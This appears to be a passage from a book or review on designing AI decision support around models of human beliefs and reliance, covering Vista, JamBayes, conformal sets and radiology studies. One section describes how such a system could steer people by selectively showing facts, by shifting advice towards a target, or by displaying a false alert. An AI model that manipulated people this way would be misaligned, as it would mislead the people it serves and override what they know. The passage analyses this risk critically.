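1. Score each past case as 1 minus the machine's probability for the true answer.
2. Separate the cases where the person's set contained the truth from those where it didn't.
3. In the first group, find the score that a fraction 1 − ε of cases don't exceed. This is the threshold for keeping the person's proposals.
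4. In the second group, do the same with 1 − δ. This is the threshold for adding new answers.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.98 and 0.60. The system keeps an answer the person proposes if the machine gives it a probability of at least 0.02, and adds any other answer the machine gives at least 0.40. For a blurred photograph, the person proposes "dog" and "wolf", and the machine gives "bear" 0.55, "dog" 0.30, "fox" 0.14 and "wolf" 0.01. The final set is "dog" and "bear".

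The guarantee holds even if the machine's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets will then be larger. It requires new cases to resemble the past ones. In one test on the distorted photographs, the human sets contained the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. The designers aimed to keep the correct answer in 95 per cent of those cases and recover it in 70 per cent of the others, which implies total coverage of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 90 per cent. The observed coverage was also 90 per cent. The table gives coverage and average set size for this and three other tests.

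| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, strongest distortion | 80%, 2.00 | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Photographs, milder distortion | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 2.27 | 98%, 1.43 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 90%, 9.12 | 93%, 3.14 |

The joint sets were smaller than the machine's at similar coverage in every row. However, the "person" in the photograph tests was a summary of several people's labels, which is probably better than one person's. The diagnosis tests used synthetic patient records, and a rule-based system generated the human proposals, so we can conclude little about doctors from them.

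People may also change what they propose once they know how the machine responds, so the old thresholds may fail. A second version of the method adjusts a threshold after every case. With ε = 0.05 and a step size of 0.05, the threshold for keeping proposals rises by 0.0475 each time the system drops a correct proposal and falls by 0.0025 each time it keeps a correct one, so one mistake balances nineteen successes. Over many cases, the error rates approach their targets even if the person's behaviour changes. But this version, like conversation calibration, needs the true answer after each case.

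Both guarantees are averages, so, like ordinary calibration, they can hold overall but fail for particular groups. A system that keeps 95 per cent of a reader's correct proposals overall might keep 99 per cent for younger patients and 91 per cent for older ones. Designers who know which groups matter to the reader can check coverage in each group if they have enough cases.

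## Choosing what to show from a model of what the person would conclude

A system with reliable probabilities still has to choose what to show the person. A monitoring system may have hundreds of readings, and someone with only seconds to act can't read them all. If the system can predict what the person would conclude from each possible display, it can choose the one that leads to the best expected decision.

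### Vista's two models

The Vista project began in 1991 at NASA's Mission Control in Houston. Flight engineers there had to make quick decisions during burns, when the Space Shuttle fired an engine to change its course. Continuing a burn with a failing engine could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (1992), describe a cluttered main screen and a secondary screen that showed trends as a large table of numbers.

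Vista's first model was a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. It calculated the probability of each fault from the readings, allowing for broken sensors as well as broken engines. Horvitz and Barry call it the gold-standard model, meaning the best one available.

The second model represented what an operator would believe after seeing the same readings. Expert trainers built it by starting with the gold-standard network, removing distinctions and connections that trainees don't know about, and reassessing the probabilities. For example, experienced engineers know that some sensors produce a wavy signal when they fail. A network representing a trainee might lack that connection, so it would predict that the trainee would suspect the engine after seeing the signal. Horvitz and Barry report that the models behaved like users at a given level of training,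 but they give no figures.

Predicting trainees' actions from a model of their beliefs also requires an assumption about how they choose, and the researchers tried two. The first is that trainees choose whatever seems best given their own beliefs and preferences. The second, weaker assumption is that trainees are more likely to choose an action the better it looks to them.

### The value of a display

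Let E be all the evidence the machine has, S the part already on the screen, and e the extra data it might add. The utility of taking action A in state H after a delay t is u(A, H, t). The gold-standard model uses all the evidence, so it gives the action an expected utility of

U(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t),

where the sum covers every possible state H. The person sees only S, and the system can't be sure what they will do. The person model therefore supplies p(A | S), the probability of each action given the current display. If the system changes nothing, the expected utility is the sum of p(A | S) × U(A, t) over all actions.

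Adding e changes the probabilities of the actions and also the delay, from t to a longer t′. The difference is the expected value of displayed information, or EVDI:

EVDI = Σ p(A | S, e) × U(A, t′) − Σ p(A | S) × U(A, t).

The person model predicts the action, and the gold-standard model scores it. A trainee's mistaken belief therefore affects which action is predicted, but not how that action is scored.

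A simpler measure, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI), assumes an expert who reasons exactly like the gold-standard model but sees only the display. This assumption removes the uncertainty about the person's action and the need to build a model of trainees. Apart from the loss from delay, EVRI is zero if the extra data would not change the expert's action. It can be negative, because one reading may mislead an expert who sees it without the others.

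Highly informative data can be a poor choice to show if the person is likely to misread it. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between showing the most informative data and showing data that the person and the algorithm interpret similarly.

### A possible leak

Suppose an engine may have a leak. Halting it incurs a loss of 20. Continuing incurs a loss of 100 if there is a leak and nothing otherwise. Given all the evidence, the probability of a leak is 0.5, so continuing has an expected loss of 50. A trainee who sees the basic display will halt with probability 0.3. Trend data would raise this to 0.9, but the delay from reading it adds a loss of 4.

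| | Basic display | With trend data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from halting | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Cost from continuing | 0.7 × 50 = 35 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 41 | 27 |

Showing the trend data is worth 14. Suppose a more experienced trainee halts with probability 0.8 on the basic display and 0.9 with the trend data. Showing the data to this trainee would not be worthwhile, because the gain of 3 from better decisions would be smaller than the loss of 4 from the delay.

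An expert halts whenever the evidence on the screen puts the probability of a leak above 0.2. If the basic display already does this, the trend data only wastes time, and its value is −4. If the trend data raises the probability from below 0.2 on the basic display to above 0.2, its value is 26.

These results depend on the accuracy of both models. If leaks were actually present in 10 per cent of such cases instead of 50, continuing would have an expected cost of 10 and would be the better choice. Showing the trend data would then do harm, with a value of −10. Designers also need to check that the person model's predictions are calibrated.

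### What reached Mission Control

The version called Vista-II went into service in 1993, according to Horvitz and Barry. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, reports that it showed the probability of each fault and rated four possible actions: continuing the burn, stopping it, or switching to one of two backup configurations. When the probability of any fault passed a threshold, a detailed list of faults replaced the summary. Engineers could adjust the threshold and open any display from a menu. The system modelled the engine but not the engineer's beliefs.

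By 1995 the researchers had built EVRI into a prototype of Vista-III, where it used colour to highlight critical readings. They expected NASA to certify the new version within a year. EVDI was still a proposal. Only experts made decisions during real missions, so EVRI, the simpler measure, suited live use. Horvitz and Barry thought EVDI would be more useful for training. EVDI also took more work, because someone had to model the trainees.

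### Warning drivers about surprises

*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2005, posted online in 2012) describes JamBayes, a later system that used simple averages in place of the trainers' networks. It forecast traffic at 22 bottlenecks around Seattle, and more than 2,500 people used it on their phones and computers. Its main model drew on road sensors, accident reports, the weather and the dates of major sporting events.

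The user model represented what a regular commuter would expect. For each bottleneck, it recorded how often traffic was jammed in each 15-minute period of the week, taking weather and holidays into account. If the actual state of the road had a probability of 0.10 or less under this model, JamBayes marked it as surprising. Examples might include a jam on a Sunday afternoon or a clear road at rush hour.

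JamBayes was also designed to predict surprises half an hour ahead, when traffic at the bottleneck still looked normal. The researchers trained a model on past surprises and the data available to the system at least 30 minutes before each one. For example, after an accident at one bottleneck, the model gave a 0.5 probability, at certain times of day, that traffic at another one across Lake Washington would soon be unusually light. In tests on a quarter of the data, the system could predict about half of the future surprises at many bottlenecks with a false-alarm rate near 0.05.

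Drivers might still find most of these alerts wrong. Suppose traffic is surprising 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 forecasts, the system would catch 25 of the 50 surprises and raise about 48 false alarms in the other 950 cases, so about one alert in three would be right.

Surprise is also a rough substitute for the value of information. A driver who gives a jam a probability of 0.30 would get no surprise alert, even if the jam would make them miss a flight. A very surprising jam isn't worth an alert if the driver has no other route and no reason to leave earlier or later. JamBayes partly dealt with relevance by letting people choose the routes and hours that mattered to them.

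The researchers do not report testing whether the flagged events surprised anyone. They acknowledge that commuters have different expectations. Someone who follows sport may already expect heavy traffic after a game, so the researchers suggest letting such people choose a user model that includes sporting events.

### Assistants that predict what people know

Spoken alerts make it easy to measure what is lost by repeating information the listener already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to monitor four simulated drones and click on any reading that became critical. A briefing before each scene covered either most or few of the coming problems. One assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other modelled what the listener knew, so if the briefing had covered a problem, it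 might say only "battery low" and use the time saved for another alert.

People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the second assistant, they detected more problems and more often rated the help as useful. The largest gain came in scenes where the briefing had covered few problems, although earlier simulations had predicted that well-informed listeners would benefit most. In those scenes, the assistant drew people's attention to more of the problems they had not heard about. The assistant had an unusual advantage in this experiment because the researchers controlled what participants knew, which a system in practical use would have to infer.

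Inferring beliefs and acting on them is much harder. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot in simulated homes. The robot keeps a table that separates facts from each person's beliefs, and it should help only when a false belief gets in someone's way. If a man is wrong about where an apple is, the robot should do nothing until he looks for the apple and can't find it. Its precise-intervention rate was 37 per cent and its task accuracy was 14 per cent. Vision-language models given the same task directly scored at most about 12 and 4 per cent.

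A correct inference about a belief may not lead to a useful action. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested six configurations of language models on household and scheduling tasks. Success at inferring beliefs, using them in decisions and completing the task did not reliably occur together.

*TriDrive* (2026) presents a joint model of the driver, the vehicle and the road. The model ran in a car during a road study, but here too the researchers did not use its forecasts to decide whether to warn the driver, partly because adding them had not consistently improved warnings in earlier tests. Participants found the warnings more appropriate and timely, but also more annoying.

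The closest recent relative of EVDI concerns explanations written by a language model. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether a human or an AI had written a short text. A language model supplied hints about what to look for but no verdict. The method had three stages:

1. Volunteers made 21,263 judgements after reading texts with hints.
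2. The researchers trained a person model to predict how likely people were to answer "AI", given a text and its hints.
3. They trained a language model to write hints that, according to the person model, would make the correct answer more likely.

As in EVDI, one model predicts the person's response, and the method scores that response against a more reliable reference. Here the reference is the known author of each training text instead of EVDI's gold-standard model.

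Given two sets of hints for the same text, the person model identified the more helpful set only 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, but this was enough to be useful. People who saw the trained hints were right 63.8 per cent of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points better than with the alternatives in the same experiment. One alternative used judgements from a language model playing the part of a person, so data from real people appears to have mattered. Language models were already good at this task by themselves, so the improvement in human decisions does not establish complementarity, in which people and machines together do better than either alone.

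### Giving the calculation another goal

The formula for EVDI does not specify whose utility it should maximise. Suppose the company running the engine display loses 60 instead of 20 whenever an engine halts, because of a penalty in its contract. If its designers put that figure into the formula, the expected cost is 53 with the basic display and 63 with the trend data, so the system will leave the trend data off the screen. Everything on the screen will still be true, but the trainee will probably continue despite an even chance of a leak.

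A system can mislead someone considerably just by choosing what to show them. Suppose a diagnosis starts at even odds and four independent findings bear on it. Two favour the disease with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, and two count against it with a ratio of 1/4 each. Together they leave the probability at 0.50. A reader who sees only the two findings that favour the disease will put the probability at 0.94, and one who sees only the other two will put it at 0.06.

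The effect of showing someone selected facts depends on whether they consider why those facts were selected. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a naive reader, who takes the selected facts at face value, with a sophisticated one, who knows the selection rule and allows for it. In their model, the algorithm and the reader want the same thing, and the sophisticated reader always does at least as well as the naive one. Yet a selection designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. They therefore recommend designing the selection for naive readers, which is also easier to compute.

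Guo and Spiess tested this approach in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same features. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price, because the algorithm has the full record and can leave out facts that would lead the reader away from the right answer. They acknowledge that an algorithm designed for a different goal could use the same ability to lead the reader towards a wrong answer.

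An adviser can go further and change the recommendation itself. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who wants someone's final estimate to land on a target r. The target may be the truth, or it may serve an institution's interests. The person starts with an estimate μ₀ and may also consult their own AI assistant, which recommends S_P. The adviser's best recommendation is

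r + (r − μ₀)/r_A + Δ(r − S_P).

Here r_A is the weight the person gives the adviser relative to their own first estimate. Δ is zero if the person never consults the assistant and increases with the probability that they do.

Suppose a person's initial estimate is 100, an adviser wants them to conclude 120, and they give the adviser's figure the same weight as their own. Without an assistant, the adviser should recommend 140, because the average of 100 and 140 is 120. If the person always consults an assistant that estimates 110, and weights all three figures equally, the adviser should recommend 150. The calculation is the same whether 120 is the adviser's honest estimate or a figure that benefits the adviser's employer. It also depends on the adviser knowing the weights, since a person who trusts the adviser completely will accept 140 and end up 20 too high.

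Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this with 69 people who forecast figures such as the number of applications for a city grant. In some rounds, the researchers set the adviser's recommendation as far from the true answer as the assistant's, but on the opposite side, without telling participants. The average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −15.4 to 4.5, so the adjustment may have had no benefit. The errors in the two recommendations would have cancelled exactly if people had averaged them, but in earlier rounds with two AI advisers, people had given about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. Adjusting the advice also required knowing the true answer, which a real adviser would not know.

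### Informing and steering

A system that shares the person's goal can still misinform them. In the engine example, a false "leak confirmed" message might make the trainee halt immediately every time. The expected cost would fall to 20, so the message would be worth 21, more than the genuine trend data. A system using EVDI would select the false message if its designers allowed it. Vista avoided this problem by selecting from real readings and the results of its own inference.

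An informative display has to report what the machine has observed or concluded, without adjusting it to influence the person. An adviser who believes the answer is 120 but recommends 140 does not meet this requirement, even if the adviser means well.

The display should also keep working when the person knows how the system chose it. A trainee who learns that trend data appears when it could change their decision has no reason to ignore it. But someone who learns that the adviser turned 120 into 140 can undo the change, so the adjustment no longer works. Access to the remaining data also helps, because a person who suspects a one-sided selection can check it. Vista's menu allowed this, although people in a hurry may not look.

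The hardest requirement is to allow for information that only the person has, because EVDI scores actions using the machine's evidence. If an engineer has just learned that a pressure sensor is faulty, a system that lacks this information will still favour the display most likely to make them halt. The more accurately the system predicts the engineer's response, the better it can overcome their doubts, even when those doubts are correct.

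In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A machine recommended an answer, and GPT-4 wrote an argument for that recommendation from each fact about the case. A model of the person predicted how each argument would affect their decision, and the system chose arguments to "nudge" them towards a target answer. It set the target by combining the machine's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have answered alone, using Kerrigan and colleagues' method.

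In both tasks, people who saw the arguments the method chose were significantly more accurate than people who saw arguments in random order, and they followed wrong recommendations less often. They also needed fewer rounds, about 3 instead of 5 when judging incomes.

The arguments were GPT-4's justifications and not necessarily the machine's real reasons. All of them supported the machine's recommendation, so when the target was the opposite answer, the system had to choose arguments that it predicted would turn people against the recommendation. The target was based on a prediction of the person's answer instead of the answer itself, so it left out anything that only the person knew. People in this experiment had little private information because they saw only the listed facts, but a judge who has spoken to the defendant would have more.

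Showing evidence without aiming at a target answer can also work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI with no model of what each person believed gave people several kinds of help in checking whether statements were factually correct. Showing them search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy significantly, to 73.3 per cent, while showing them the AI's judgements and confidence did not.

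## Predicting how a person will use the machine's advice

When a person makes the final decision, the system needs to predict both their first opinion and how much weight they will give its advice. Two people reading the same scan may both put the probability of disease at 0.40. After the machine reports 0.80, one moves to 0.70 and orders a biopsy, while the other moves to 0.45 and doesn't. A model that predicts only first opinions would make the same prediction for both.

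### When informative advice does harm

Amin and colleagues express the effect of advice as a difference:

benefit of advice = v(A | H) − penalty for misuse.

Here v(A | H) is the marginal value of the machine's information, defined earlier. The penalty is the average distance between the person's decision and the best decision they could have made with the same information. The equation is exact for squared error and log loss.

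The kind of misuse they study is correlation neglect. In their model, many independent clues bear on an unknown quantity. The person sees some of the clues, and the machine reports the average of the ones it sees. Overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has:

λ = clues that both have / clues that the machine has.

A person with correlation neglect treats all the machine's clues as new, and so counts the shared ones twice.

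Suppose the person has 10 clues, each with an error variance of 100, and general knowledge equivalent to another 10 clues. The person already has two thirds of the machine's clues. The table shows how the expected squared error changes as the machine improves.

| Machine's clues | Person alone | Machine alone | Advised person, neglecting overlap | Advised person, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
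| 3 | 5.00 | 7.69 | 5.10 | 4.91 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 5.26 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| 12 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 4.69 | 4.38 |

In the first row, the report has a marginal value of about 0.1, but the penalty for misuse is about 0.2, so the person does worse with the advice than without it. In the second row, the advised person does better than either the person or the machine alone. In the third, the machine alone would do better than the advised person.

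Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision (1 divided by the error variance) of the general knowledge, the person's clues and the machine's clues. Advice improves on the person alone if λ is below one half, or if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

The machine alone does better than the advised person when τ_A is greater than

[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ.

In the example, these thresholds are 6.7 and 11.1 clues. The order in which a growing machine passes them depends on the overlap:

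| Overlap | Best choice as the machine improves |
|---|---|
| Low: λ below 1/2 | Advised person, then machine alone |
| Middle: λ between 1/2 and λ̄ | Person alone, then advised person, then machine alone |
| High: λ above λ̄ | Person alone, then machine alone |

The upper limit λ̄ is 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)), or 0.75 in the example. The lower limit is one half because, when the machine is weak, the harm from counting an old clue twice is about equal to the benefit of adding a new one.

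A machine can improve without reducing its overlap with the person. If it draws more clues at random from the same pool, the person will already have about the same share of them as before. A new sensor or data source could change that share. The model also predicts that a sufficiently good machine will always do better alone, but only because it assumes that the person never learns to allow for overlap.

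### Adding trust

People may also give a machine's advice too little weight, or too much, for reasons unrelated to overlap. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no questions and add this possibility. The person's final log odds are

w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A,

where ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the log likelihood ratios of the person's evidence and the machine's. The weights depend on two parameters. Awareness, α, runs from 0 for someone who ignores overlap to 1 for someone who allows for it fully. Trust, β, multiplies the weight on the machine's evidence, so a person with β = 0.5 gives it half the weight they otherwise would.

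For someone with no awareness of overlap, the weights are 1 and β. Advice can harm them only if the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which is 0.50 with full trust (β = 1) and 0.75 with half trust. Distrust can therefore protect people who count evidence twice, but it also wastes a good machine's advice. At an overlap of 0.50, the machine alone outperforms a half-trusting person once its evidence is 1.41 times as strong as theirs, compared with 1.62 times for a fully trusting person.

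Double counting alone does little harm in this model. With full trust, the worst case is a machine that has a third of the person's clues and nothing else. Someone who is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone would then be right 74.8 per cent with advice. If people do much worse than that on yes-or-no questions, they are probably making some other mistake, such as trusting the machine too much.

### Estimating trust from ChatBench

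Kong and colleagues estimated both parameters from ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and rated their confidence, then answered again after consulting one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Assistance raised accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent.

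| Language model | Model alone | Worker with model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference for Llama was not significant, so neither pairing clearly achieved complementarity.

Separating a person's awareness of overlap from their trust in the machine requires two machines that overlap to different degrees with what the person already knows. Someone who allows for overlap will give less weight to the machine that repeats more of what they know, while someone who ignores it will weight both machines alike. Suppose the person and both machines have equally strong evidence, and the overlaps (λ) are 0.2 and 0.6. The weight on each machine is then β/(1 + αλ), where α is awareness and β is trust. Equal weights would imply no awareness (α = 0). If the person instead gives the machines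 weights of 0.50 and 0.375, the ratio of 1.33 implies full awareness (α = 1), and the size of the weights implies β = 0.6.

For the ChatBench workers, estimated trust was 0.285, meaning they gave the machine's information a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. The ideal weight assumes that workers know how reliable the machine is on each question. The researchers calculated this reliability from about 50 separate answers by the machine to the same question, but the workers saw only one conversation, so some of the apparent distrust may be due to missing information. The estimate also depends on a cap the researchers set on the log odds, which would otherwise be infinite in the 62 per cent of pairs where the machine's separate answers were all right or all wrong. Different caps gave trust estimates between 0.22 and 0.37.

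The data provide much less information about awareness. One estimation method gave 0.315 and another gave 1, though several tests ruled out complete neglect. The fit also assumes normally distributed evidence and a decision rule that adds weighted log odds, and it reduces four possible answers to "right" and "wrong". Each worker used only one of the models, so the comparison depends on the two groups of workers being alike.

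Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of overlap were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at 0.20, and about zero in moral reasoning. At the estimated level of trust, double counting could make advice harmful only if overlap exceeded 0.86. ChatBench therefore provides evidence about trust but barely tests the prediction that informative advice can do harm.

To find out how much accuracy would improve if workers trusted the machine more appropriately, the researchers simulated a rule for cases where the two disagreed. It chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the machine's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the machine in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7 per cent, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the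 rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read the machine's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

### Radiologists with and without advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of misuse in 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probabilities of conditions visible on chest X-rays from 324 patients. In some cases they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the histories.

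The researchers ran the experiment in three ways, because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions, so no one saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

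The second and third versions show how a person's opinion of the same patient changes. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Access to the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between their answers and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0 per cent, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

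The average was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, the researchers fitted an equation for the radiologist's log odds after seeing the AI:

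log odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own evidence).

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. In the best-fitting version, d was close to 1 and b was smaller, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

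A radiologist who only underweights the AI's advice will move in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes their decision, the change is an improvement. A radiologist who ignores the dependence between the AI's evidence and their own can move in the wrong direction, for example by counting the same faint shadow on the X-ray twice.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability, the cost of errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best choice was usually the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely a radiologist with the AI's advice. Using both would be best far more often if radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with their own reading. The researchers calculated these results from the experimental data, assuming that radiologists would read cases the same way if they knew the AI had already removed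 the easy ones.

### Predicting accuracy without a model of beliefs

That assumption matters for any system that selects cases, because people may change their effort or their opinion of the machine when they learn how the system selects them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised in 2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, address it with a method that requires no equation for how people form beliefs. They estimate a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated machine report a probability of x. If the machine decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The system should automate a case when this probability exceeds V(x).

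Suppose a third of cases have x = 0.1, a third have 0.5 and a third have 0.9. People are right 85 per cent of the time when they see 0.1 or 0.9, and 70 per cent when they see 0.5.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person without advice | 70.0% |
| Machine alone | 76.7% |
| Person always advised | 80.0% |
| Machine decides at 0.1 and 0.9, person decides at 0.5 | 83.3% |

The first row follows from V because the three probabilities average 0.5, and someone who sees no advice is in the same position as someone who sees 0.5. If V is convex (curves upwards), as it is here, showing people the exact probability always works at least as well as hiding or blurring it.

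The key assumption is that V stays the same when the design changes. A person who sees 0.7 must be equally likely to answer correctly whether the system shows them every case or only the difficult ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this by having people judge whether claims were true or false. Their preregistered plan (2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*) was for 2,000 participants to each judge 8 claims in every condition. They estimated V in one round and used it to predict the accuracy of five designs in a second. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

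The estimated V was convex, and people followed confident advice too little. The best design therefore automated the cases where the machine was confident and showed people the machine's probability on the rest. Hiding the probability in those remaining cases made no detectable difference. If people had to decide every case, showing the probability was significantly better than showing nothing, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability.

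The fact-checkers and the radiologists underused the machine for different reasons. The radiologists gave its evidence too little weight, while the fact-checkers responded to it about correctly but were too confident in their own evidence. Persuading people that the machine is accurate might help the radiologists, but it wouldn't correct the fact-checkers' overconfidence.

The same V can also predict the effect of a better machine without another experiment, if people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever machine reports it. The fact-checkers had advice from GPT-4o. With the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best design would still pass some statements to people, but the design would be only negligibly more accurate than the machine alone.

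### Inferring reliance from final choices

Many of these studies record what a person thinks before the advice appears. In practice, people often see the question and the advice together, so there is no record of what they would have answered alone. Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers developed a cognitive model that treats that answer as a hidden variable and infers the pattern of reliance on the advice that best explains people's final choices.

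Suppose a person answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly without advice, but only 49 per cent of similar questions when the machine's advice is wrong. If they abandon a correct answer for the machine's with probability r, then 0.70 × (1 − r) = 0.49, and r is 0.30. This calculation requires the person to answer some questions without advice, and those questions must be as difficult as the ones where the advice is wrong. If the machine tends to fail on questions that people also find hard, part of the fall in accuracy will look like reliance.

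Tejeda and colleagues compared experiments in which people saw the advice immediately with experiments in which they answered before seeing it. In both, the reliance inferred by the model closely tracked people's behaviour.

Reliance can change considerably over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported at first, and 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, and others almost none. A single reliance figure from the first months would therefore have been wrong for many individuals and, before long, for the group. The fall in rejections doesn't show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or were checking it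 less closely.

### Bare recommendations and selective advisers

Adding weighted log odds may be a poor model when the machine gives only a recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

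People changed their opinions most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They changed them less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI agreed with a confident opinion. Bayes' rule instead predicts that people who are unsure change their opinions the most. A simpler rule comes closer to the observed behaviour. Under this rule, people keep an opinion that already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest opinion that does fit. The table compares the two rules after the recommendation "More likely Over 21", assuming a likelihood ratio of 3 for Bayes' rule and a move halfway to 0.50 for the simpler rule.

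| Belief before advice | Bayes' rule | Moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

A rule of this kind predicted average beliefs in new data better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule like the one in the radiology experiment. The patterns appeared even when participants received details of the AI's accuracy. However, only 46.7 per cent of individuals clearly had a point beyond which advice that agreed with them no longer changed their beliefs.

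How people use advice may also depend on how often they receive it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice, and the other had one that told users it would advise selectively. The researchers chose at random when it would stay silent, so its advice was no better than the other AI's.

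People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. The self-described experts found constant advice tiring to evaluate, and accepted less of it as the experiment went on. This decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave no advice. All the advice was appropriate, so accepting more of it was always good. If an adviser makes mistakes, people who accept more of its advice could also accept more errors.

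This result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that V stays the same. The fact-checking experiment suggests that the assumption can work well on average, but withholding advice could make experts more receptive and novices less so, which would change how each group responds without changing the average. Designers who plan to withhold advice should therefore estimate V separately for users with different levels of confidence in their own expertise.

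### Withhold, show, delay, or present only what is new

Withholding advice makes sense when the machine is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, or when past cases show that its uncertain reports mislead people. It isn't justified merely because people do poorly with the advice. In ChatBench, workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone but far better than they did unaided, so removing the advice would have been a serious mistake if a person had to make the final decision.

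Showing advice is the better choice when people do better with it than without it, and either do better than the machine when advised or have to make the decision anyway. A system can make this choice case by case. It might decide alone when its confidence is high and, in other cases, either show people its probability, as in the fact-checking experiment, or leave them to decide unaided, as for many of the X-rays.

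If the system delays its advice until the person has given a first answer, it gets an independent opinion that it can put into a formula or compare with the final answer to measure reliance directly. But the person has to think about every case twice, and the delay may not improve how they combine their opinion with the machine's. The radiology experiment found no evidence that the order of readings affected the quality of diagnoses.

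A machine can avoid double counting by reporting only what is new to the person. In the first row of the clue example, the machine has three clues and the person already has two of them. If the machine reports only the third, a person who treats its report as independent is right. Their expected error falls to 4.76, compared with 5.10 for the same person after the ordinary report and 4.91 for someone who uses the ordinary report perfectly. Amin and colleagues suggest training machines to do this by having them predict what people miss.

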